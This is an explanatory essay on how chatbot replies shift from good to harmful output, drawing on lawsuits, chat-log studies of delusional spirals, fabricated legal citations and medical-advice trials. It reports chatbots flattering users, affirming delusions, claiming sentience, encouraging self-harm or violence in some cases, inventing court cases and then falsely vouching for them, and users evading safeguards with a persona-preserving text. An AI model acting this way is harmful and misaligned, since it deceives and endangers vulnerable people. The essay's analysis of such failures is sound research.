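# Sudden shifts in chatbot behaviour from desirable to undesirable output, and why they are hard to predict

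## What a behavioural shift is and how a chatbot produces its text

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions, draft text and give advice. Their output is usually useful, or at least harmless. But a chatbot that has been giving good answers sometimes starts to give harmful, misleading or wrong ones, and the user may not notice. This change from desirable to undesirable output is a behavioural shift.

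Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, experienced such a shift over a long conversation and described it to the NPR reporter Shannon Bond in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). For a couple of years Brooks had asked ChatGPT everyday questions, such as whether a dog that had eaten shepherd's pie was in danger. In May 2025 he asked one about pi. The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics, and ChatGPT's replies began to credit him with a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he had never finished high school, the replies presented this as a point in his favour. Later replies contained the claim that his mathematics could break encryption, and he contacted government authorities in two countries to warn them. He stopped believing the claims after he put them to Gemini, Google's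 chatbot. According to Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours.

It is hard to say at which message the good answers stopped. A question about pi has a harmless answer, and the claim about encryption was plainly false, but there was a lot of text in between, much of it friendly and some of it probably true. Counting or predicting shifts therefore requires a definition that settles such cases.

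### Three time scales

Ciaperoni and colleagues, a group at Italian universities, supply the most exact definition, for changes between successive versions of a model. As Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, set it out, one first chooses a behaviour and a score B that measures it. A shift has occurred when

|B(new version) − B(old version)| > ε,

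where ε is a threshold that depends on the score and on the use. Their invented example is a medical chatbot that should tell people with urgent symptoms to call for help. Three successive versions do so in 85%, 90% and 20% of test cases. With ε at 10 percentage points, the step from 85 to 90 is no shift and the fall from 90 to 20 is one. (The change behind that fall, in the example, is only an added prompt to reason step by step, so a "new version" need not involve any retraining.) The definition also counts improvements. For the problem at hand only changes for the worse matter.

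The same comparison works over shorter spans, with later replies compared to earlier ones over many turns. A turn is one message from the user or one reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT's first reply may rightly refer the person to a crisis line, while a reply much later in the same long conversation may break the company's safeguards.

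A shift can also happen inside a single reply. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took replies from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and regenerated the rest of each reply many times from each successive word to compare the final answers. For one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th word or word fragment, where the regenerated answers shifted sharply to a wrong name, Mia Sara. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, use the term "critical window" for the few steps in which some feature of the final output is determined. One example is a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude went from writing code to browsing pictures of Yellowstone. In three small models, they found that such windows often coincided with reasoning mistakes.

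These time scales can overlap. A product may be updated during a conversation that lasts for weeks, and a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the length of the conversation or the new version changed the replies.

### What does not count as a shift

If a chatbot gives the wrong answer to the very first question, its behaviour hasn't shifted, because it was wrong from the start. Ordinary accuracy testing can find the fault. The best-known forecasting work, by the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University, does not separate these cases from shifts. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) treats a reply that is undesirable from its first phrase as a shift after zero desirable outputs, and derives "immediate" and "delayed" shifts from the same formula. Only a delayed shift, or an immediate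 one that follows good earlier replies, is a change in the sense used above.

A single random error is not a shift either. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so even a model that strongly favours the true answer will occasionally produce a false one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating such an accident as evidence of what the model favoured. This mistake is easy to make in long conversations. If every reply carries a 1% chance of a serious error, whatever came before it, about 63% of conversations will contain at least one after 100 replies, although the chatbot is exactly as reliable at the end as at the beginning. Demonstrating a shift requires showing that the chance of a bad reply has risen, for instance by rerunning the same conversation several times from the same point.

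Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, find three common routes to bad output in their case studies: a single trick prompt written to defeat the safeguards (a "jailbreak"), slow escalation by the user over a long exchange, and conversations whose content leads to bad output without anyone intending it. They find the last particularly concerning because it exposes people to unsafe replies they never sought. A jailbreak instead tests how well a product withstands attack. Slow escalation is harder to classify because the same messages might come from someone probing for a weakness, someone whose distress is deepening, or a researcher testing the chatbot with a script that escalates on purpose.

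### "Undesirable" and "unnoticed"

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, count text as undesirable if it is false, misleading, accurate but harmful, off topic or merely repetitive. This broad definition covers both a small model that gets stuck repeating a phrase and a commercial chatbot that confirms a delusion, and it is far from clear that we can learn much about the second failure from evidence about the first.

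The remedy is to set the standard for a stated use before looking at the output. Much of what Brooks read would pass as encouragement if a teacher wrote it to a nervous student. Whether it was undesirable depends on who was reading and what the chatbot was for. Someone who chooses the standard after reading the transcript can find a turning point almost anywhere. The medical example above shows the better practice of choosing the test cases, a yes-or-no criterion for each reply, and a threshold in advance.

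"Unnoticed" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the user or the developer. The user may miss a shift, as Brooks did for a long time. A developer can miss one that is obvious to the user. OpenAI has acknowledged cases in which harmful content got through because its automatic filter underestimated the severity. A developer may also see a score fall between versions while each user, who sees only a few replies, notices nothing odd. When both miss the shift, it is discovered only if somebody later checks the logs. Shifts are hard to notice partly because the prose stays fluent. Huo and Johnson point out that a change in meaning from sentence to sentence can be harder to detect than a change at the level of single words.

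### How the text comes about

The core of a chatbot is a language model, which takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this many times to produce a reply. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

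A chatbot's input is the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a flattering reply at turn 10 is part of the input from which the model computes turn 12. In Shkolnikov's account of a standard model whose parameters (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, the history of tokens determines the model's internal state, the state determines a score for each possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. Chance can enter only at the selection. But the selected token becomes part of the history, so a random error can change the direction of everything that follows and become a behavioural shift.

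This order also separates the three time scales. Between versions, the developer changes the model or the instructions around it, so the same question can get a different answer. Over many turns, the model may stay the same while only the conversation grows. Within one reply, the user's words also stay fixed, and the only new text is the model's own output.

In a thought experiment by Shkolnikov, a user asks a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and to answer only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number. If the software allows no randomness until that last question and then allows it, different runs may give different numbers. The model's state was identical in every run up to that point, so it had not fixed which number each run would give. Similarly, a conversation may end badly even though nothing at its start fixed that ending.

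The model represents each token position by a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, the operation that lets one position draw on earlier ones. An attention head compares the current position with itself and each earlier position using a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and sums the results. The dot product is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The head turns the dot products into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions. Another part of the layer then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the scores for the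 next token.

How the software picks a token from the scores depends on a setting called temperature. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the rule. If s(w) is the score of token w and T the temperature, then

P(w) = e^(s(w)/T) / Σ e^(s(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. In the textbook example "all" is 1.33 times as likely as "the" at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the ratio is 1.78, and at T = 0.1 it is nearly 18. As T approaches zero the most probable token always wins, a procedure known as greedy decoding. The same history then always gives the same reply. This matters for the search for causes, because Johnson and Huo show GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, moving from desirable to undesirable sentences under greedy decoding. Random selection may cause some flips, but it cannot be the cause of all of them.

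A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful passage as readily as a helpful one. Post-training turns it into an assistant and teaches it what to refuse, using example conversations, human ratings and sometimes written principles. The model still generates text from probabilities over possible next words. Lu and colleagues, who studied three openly available models, conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character, so the model can slip out of that character during a conversation, which they call persona drift.

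Commercial products add protections outside the model. OpenAI has described filters that block replies, staff who review conversations about harming others, and prompts to take a break in very long sessions. It also re-routes some sensitive conversations to safer models and lets adults name a trusted contact for moments of crisis. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more recent OpenAI measure: short notes on earlier warning signs that carry over from one chat to the next, since a message can look innocent without what came before. A user may therefore see a shift because a filter fails, even though the model behaves as before. GPT-2 has neither post-training nor filters, so an experiment on it doesn't measure how often a protected product would let the same output through.

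### Three kinds of forecast

Predicting these shifts can mean several things. One is estimating how often they happen, such as how many of a thousand conversations of a given kind will turn bad. A developer who replays a fixed set of test conversations on each new version can estimate this rate without knowing what causes the shifts. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test conversations resemble real ones.

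A second kind of forecast identifies which conversations are at risk. It is more useful because a developer could step in, but it is difficult because shifts are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose one conversation in a thousand shifts, and a warning system catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 51 alarms per thousand conversations, of which about one would be real. A flagged conversation would be about 18 times as likely to shift as an average one, but acting on every flag would mean interrupting about 50 conversations that would not have shifted.

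The hardest forecast to make is of the exact turn or sentence at which the output will change. Johnson and Huo's formula offers such a forecast in the form of a tipping point, n*, which is the number of desirable outputs before the first undesirable one. If these forecasts were reliable for every conversation, they would also give the risk and the rate, because one could count the conversations in which a shift was due. But the risk and the rate do not give the moment of the shift. For example, knowing that therapy-like chats go wrong more often than coding chats does not give the turn at which a particular chat will go wrong. A forecast that a reply will go bad "at once" or "later" is also much weaker than one that specifies the fourth sentence.

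Over many turns, any forecast of when the shift will happen depends on messages the user has not yet written, so it must either be conditional on those messages or be recomputed after each one. Within a single reply, greedy decoding means that the conversation so far already determines the text, so a developer can predict the shift perfectly by generating the reply and reading it before the user does. A formula is useful only if it gives the answer sooner or with less computation than that, or shows which change to the conversation would prevent the shift.

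An early signal inside the model is also not a forecast by itself. For yes-or-no questions, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines a commitment time: the first token at which the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" favours the eventual answer by a set margin, provided the favoured side never changes again before the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens from there to the visible answer, so a positive lead means that the answer had settled before anyone could read it. But one can compute the commitment time only afterwards, because it depends on the final answer and the absence of later reversals. A live warning system would have to detect the settled state without that information, and would be wrong whenever the scores reversed again.

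## Court cases and chat logs of harmed users

Much of the public evidence that behavioural shifts hurt people comes from lawsuits and from chat logs that users have given to researchers. The lawsuits are better known, but they are weak evidence about shifts because a complaint is one side's account of a conversation, and its lawyers choose which messages to quote. As of late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen's (2026) case-by-case review of the court dockets, *ai chatbot lawsuits*.

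### The lawsuits

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine asked ChatGPT about ordinary interests such as jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics, and later about ways to take his own life. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place", where a trusted person might have urged him to get professional help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that its replies discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

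On this account, the subject of the boy's questions changed first. The chatbot's behaviour shifted too if it answered his early questions about suicide safely and his later ones unsafely. OpenAI's post conceding that safeguards can fail in this way came out on the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), and described improvements the company hoped to make, such as to how it blocks content. The post was about the product in general, so it doesn't show what happened in these chats.

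The parents also allege that OpenAI already blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. If they are right, part of the failure lay outside the model and could have happened without any change in the model's behaviour. Their lawyers also intend to prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*), a claim that no chat log could settle.

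The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined the Raines' suit with eleven others against OpenAI and stayed all twelve until a trial judge could be assigned. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who came to believe he had broken encryption, is also a plaintiff. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

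The case of Sewell Setzer III went further in court and then stopped. Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, most of them made by other users. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. According to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she alleged that he died by suicide as a result of long, deeply intimate conversations with the app's chatbots. The allegation is serious, but it does not quite describe a shift in behaviour, because a companion chatbot that is intimate from its first message has not changed, however unsuitable it may be for a child.

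The defendants replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that the app was not a "product" under product-liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A claim about such a defect could succeed or fail regardless of the order of the messages.

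The case did not go to trial. Moen reports from the docket that the parties announced a settlement in January 2026 and that the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October, so they cannot bring it again. The settlement terms are not on the docket. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy three days before the dismissal.

One of the newest suits, dated 14 October 2026, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that ChatGPT led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. By the father's count, the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count suggests that the conversations kept returning to one theme, but it doesn't show who raised the theme first or whether the replies grew darker. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard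 and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the legal group behind the suit expects it to join the coordinated cases.

Other suits involve delusions. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified the "paranoid delusions" of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, and helped direct them at her. Police said that he killed her and then himself, Fortune (2025) reported. The allegation leaves open whether his delusions began elsewhere. If they did, the chatbot's replies might have gone wrong because his messages were delusional, and a court would have to ask how a safe chatbot should have answered them.

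Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, published by one of the plaintiffs' legal teams, traces the coordinated suits to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In the petition that the Superior Court of California granted, the plaintiffs blame several design features, including a memory that stores personal details, human-like mannerisms, and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they feel. Memory and sycophancy could plausibly make replies worse as a conversation goes on, but so far they are the plaintiffs' theory of the cause. The suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 depend even less on how any one conversation developed. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety.

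### Nineteen complete sets of logs

Whole logs are better evidence than excerpts in a complaint, because nobody has picked out the most damning lines. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, covers the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067.

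Some participants answered a survey that asked for volunteers. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, or through journalists who had already investigated their stories and could corroborate the events. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The sample therefore consists of people who felt harmed and whose conversations contained delusional material. It is good evidence that such conversations happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often. OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of distress. The sample also leaves out cases where a chatbot went along with a strange idea for ten messages and then talked the user out of it, because those users would probably never have sent in a log.

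The researchers read through logs and drew up a list of codes, which they refined from 53 to 28 over several rounds. Each code is a yes-or-no label for something a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, a chatbot's claim to be sentient, or a reply that gives the user's ideas grand significance. The 391,562 messages were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. For each code, the model scored each message from 0 to 10, using the three messages before it as context. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a yes, but the codes about harm required at least a 9.

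They checked these labels on 560 messages, each of which three people also labelled. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of them. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Given how often the model and the humans each answered yes, they would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance. Kappa, which is zero for agreement no better than chance and one for perfect agreement, is then (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57 (0.566 in the paper). The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a related measure, so the difficulty of the task accounts for much of the disagreement.

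The direction of the errors matters more here than kappa, and the model seems to have found too much rather than too little. Half of the 560 messages were ones the model had already marked as a yes. In the other half, which the researchers drew at random, the model gave a yes 49 times and the human majority 25 times. These counts are small and pooled over all 28 codes, so they are not a sound basis for correcting any single percentage. Agreement also varied a lot between codes, with a kappa of only 0.08 for replies in which the chatbot misrepresents its own abilities.

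Most of the text came from ChatGPT. GPT-4o produced 81.0% of the messages for which the researchers knew the model, and its successor, GPT-5, produced another 11.8%. Ten participants mainly used GPT-4o, one mainly used GPT-5, and the version is unknown for the other eight. The GPT-5 replies still contained sycophancy and delusional content, but the sample was too small for the researchers to say whether GPT-5 was better. Two participants account for nearly half of all the messages, so percentages of all messages largely reflect those two people's chats. Some of the paper's figures avoid this by averaging across participants.

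### What the chatbots wrote

The paper's introduction reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, while its chart of averages across participants shows more than 70%. The category is broad and includes replies that restate what the user has just written, as a good listener might. That code, one of six, applies to 36.3% of chatbot messages. The code for grand significance is more telling, and it applies to 37.5%. One such reply described a user's idea as the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The study also has no comparison group of unharmed users. If they receive as much praise, then praise alone doesn't distinguish them from the 19 harmed users.

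The chatbots described themselves as sentient, or implied it, in 21.2% of their messages, and did so with all but one of the 19 users. Every user wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient. Romantic talk was often mutual. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

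Claims of sentience and romantic messages were both more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues tested this by predicting how many messages remained after a given one, controlling for how far along the conversation was. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. The researchers suggest that safeguards may weaken over many turns, which would be a true shift in behaviour. But the correlation could also arise because such messages kept people talking, or because the people most drawn to the subject stayed longer.

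The most serious findings are based on a small number of messages. Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as containing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

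The replies to violent thoughts were worse. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, though elsewhere the paper gives 17% for encouragement. The 17% may be a mistake, since it is almost the same as the figure for discouragement, but it is unclear which number is right. The hand check covered only the users' messages, so the count of harmful replies depends on Gemini's labels.

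Even a third of cases would not by itself show a shift, because these percentages pool replies from whole logs and don't indicate whether the safe replies came before the harmful ones.

### A flip or a slide?

The short histories that the researchers wrote for each participant are the best source for the order of events. One user began by asking for career advice, drifted into spirituality and romance, and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot played. Another became attached to a character while writing a screenplay. A third was discussing physics when the chatbot gave an incorrect explanation. The user concluded from it that it was possible to see into the future, and then decided to notify space agencies.

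Most of these cases seem to describe gradual changes. The physics case may have had something closer to a turning point, since later messages built on a specific mistake. But each history condenses hundreds or thousands of messages into a few sentences, which could easily leave out a sudden shift. The users also pushed the chatbots in different ways. One asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Another had it write a ritual text to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, and pasted that text into new conversations. In practice, using the text this way is close to a jailbreak, even if the user never meant it as an attack.

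Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, put the question into numbers. They also used the logs of 19 users, with 390,447 messages, and had a language model label each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. About 15% of the users' messages did, and about 29% of the chatbots'. They then fitted a model of how earlier messages predict the next one. In simplified form it is

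log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the next message endorses a delusion. The constant α sets the starting level. The quantity z₁ rises whenever the other party endorses a delusion, z₂ rises whenever the speaker does, and both then decay from turn to turn. The β values measure how strongly each kind of message affects the log-odds, and the half-life is the number of the speaker's turns it takes for a message's influence to halve.

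| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

A delusional message from the user has by far the strongest immediate effect, but it fades within a few replies. Two chatbot turns later, it adds only about 0.28 to the log-odds that the chatbot endorses a delusion, whereas a delusional message from the chatbot itself still adds about 0.73. The chatbot also keeps producing such messages, so their effects accumulate. With no delusional history, the typical chatbot in this model endorses a delusion in about 7% of its messages. The average accumulated influence of its own earlier output would raise that to about 19%.

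Users and chatbots both seem to contribute. Users tend to set off short, sharp rises, and the chatbot's earlier text keeps the level up afterwards. This is plausible because a chatbot's input includes its own earlier replies. Sycophancy toward the user may therefore be only part of the problem, since a chatbot that is merely consistent with itself will also carry an early error forward.

The model fits much better when it includes an influence of the chatbot on the user, but this doesn't establish causation. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening discussing the same imaginary invention, each delusional message will predict the next whether or not it causes it. The labelling may strengthen this pattern, because the language model that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so a mistaken label could carry over to the messages that followed. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge the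 limits on causal claims and point out that the decisive experiment, deliberately drawing people into delusions, would be unethical.

The logs are also an incomplete record of what the chatbot was working from. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch each time the user edits a message or asks for another answer, so Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch and drop the others. They also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which the user never sees but which can affect the reply. Anyone trying to explain why a reply went wrong at a particular turn would need those messages.

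This analysis also could not have found a tipping point if there was one. Mehta and colleagues compared a model in which influence runs in both directions with one in which it runs in only one. Both models assume that influence builds up and fades smoothly, and they didn't test either against a model in which the output flips at a threshold. Johnson and Huo have reanalysed the Stanford logs with their own formula, which includes a threshold.

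If the chatbot's earlier replies do sustain the problem, this affects how chatbots should be tested. Tests usually simulate a user prone to delusions and grade the chatbot's responses. Mehta and colleagues argue that tests should also measure recovery, by starting from a conversation in which the chatbot has already endorsed something false and checking whether it can return to the truth.

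## Costly wrong advice and whether users notice it

In most of the chat logs, the trouble built up over many messages, but wrong advice can do harm in a single reply if it is fluent and mostly right but wrong in the part the user acts on. Some of the best-documented examples come from lawyers, because the opposing side has a reason to check a court filing.

### Invented cases in court

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at the firm representing Mata, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine". He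 used its output to write a brief that cited court decisions that did not exist.

In his June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel examined the fake cases in detail. One of them, "Varghese", had a docket number and the names of three real judges, but Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". It began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A close reader would probably have become suspicious, but the colleague who signed the brief had checked it only for style.

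The lawyers also had several warnings. Schwartz looked for the full text of "Varghese" and could not find it. In March 2023 Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate most of the cases, and in April the court ordered Mata's side to produce them. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it replied that the case was real and was in the main legal databases. His firm admitted nothing until late May. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and the firm for bad faith, and wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had told the truth early.

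Many similar cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of them, which had 2,334 entries on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers court decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented material, usually fake citations, and includes a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin does not try to track every fake citation, so the true number of filings with invented material must be higher.

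The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. On 29 December 2025, however, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the whole database at 712 decisions. Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and if he later adds as many from 2026, much of the fall could disappear.

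The errors may also be getting harder to notice. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a US federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A reader can expose an invented case by looking up its name, but has to read the decision to find a false quotation from a real case.

Even a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases may not check their citations. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited one made-up precedent, promised it would not happen again, and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of his next sentence.

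### Did the output in Mata tip?

Johnson and Huo, with two co-authors, present Mata as an example of their tipping point in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026). The paper also argues that such harm is legally foreseeable. It simulates the drafting of a brief, sorting text into four types: neutral facts, correct legal reasoning, the unsettled legal question, and harmful falsehood. Each type has a vector of three numbers, and a much simplified version of attention picks the next type. From a prompt that mixes facts with the unsettled question, and with no further input from the user, the simulation produces two statements of fact, six pieces of correct reasoning and then a fabricated case.

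Restrepo and colleagues chose these vectors themselves and did not measure them in ChatGPT. The result depends heavily on the choice. Their vector for falsehood is (0.9, 0.5, 0). With 0.8 in place of 0.9 and nothing else changed, the same arithmetic never produces a fabrication.

According to Castel's findings, the real exchange also went differently. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the clock. ChatGPT described the treaty, time limits and bankruptcy law in broad terms, and advised that the answer depended on the law of the country where Mata sued. It then stated, without citing a case, that a bankruptcy does pause the clock. Castel noted that courts have generally read the treaty as aiming for a uniform time limit, so even the advice about national law was doubtful. ChatGPT produced the fake cases after Schwartz asked for case law, then for "specific holdings",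 then for more cases.

The output did get worse, but the user had just changed the request. A simpler explanation is that this version of ChatGPT tended to invent cases whenever someone asked for support that did not exist. The fault would then have been there from the start, but the first prompt did not trigger it. One could test this by opening many new conversations with the request for cases. If fake cases appeared as often as they did later in a conversation, the earlier replies did not cause them.

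I would not rule out a shift entirely.

The first reply may have gone from sound to unsound within a few sentences. At least two of the cases ChatGPT supplied were genuine, since Schwartz found them on his firm's research service, but it is unclear from his testimony whether the genuine cases came before the fake ones.

Finished briefs are even weaker evidence of the order in which a chatbot produced its citations. Cronkite News (2025) reported on an appeal over a Social Security claim in Arizona, in which the judge found 12 of the 19 cited cases to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". That brief mixed good and bad citations, but lawyers arrange citations to suit an argument, so their order on the page may not match the chatbot's. For the same reason, Charlotin's total of court cases can't be used as a count of shifts.

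### An airline policy and a severe headache

*Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) describes Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer about a policy that did not exist. A tribunal held the airline responsible for the answer, and the airline had to pay damages. This was a shift only if the chatbot had first described the airline's actual policy correctly, or would have done so earlier in the conversation.

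George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026), a tip sheet for journalists, applies Johnson's idea to health advice but gives no example. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) has a documented one, from an Oxford-led trial in which volunteers acted out medical scenarios. Two volunteers sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

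A real patient who followed the second reply might have died. The good and bad advice came in separate conversations, so this was not a shift either. Small variations in wording, or chance in the chatbot's choice of words, could have produced the difference in advice.

The same trial contains better candidates for a sudden shift. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of three models and ten scenarios. In two transcripts, the model first gave a correct answer, then added incorrect ones after the user supplied more details. The output did go from good to bad, but the new details may have misled the model, and adding wrong suggestions to a correct one is less serious than reversing it. Two out of 30 is also compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%.

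### What people did with medical advice

The trial mainly tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet searches. Doctors had set the correct answers beforehand.

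When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. The models alone were right about the course of action in 56.3% of cases and their users in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Information seems to have been lost at two stages. In conversations with users, the models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, which is about 26 percentage points lower than without users. This was partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the user's first message lacked information needed for the diagnosis. The larger loss, at least 34 points, came afterwards, when users didn't include a relevant condition from the conversation in their final answer.

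This second loss is the best evidence in the trial on whether users notice errors. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions on users' final lists, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' own judgement added very little. A few users did steer the conversation away from a mistake, and one withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Others judged the chatbot by its manner, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

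The participants were healthy volunteers who were given a written scenario and paid £2.25, and a frightened patient might be more careful or less. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether their users would do any better. In the trial, test scores and simulated patients were both poor predictors of how well real users did. When a language model played the user, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores.

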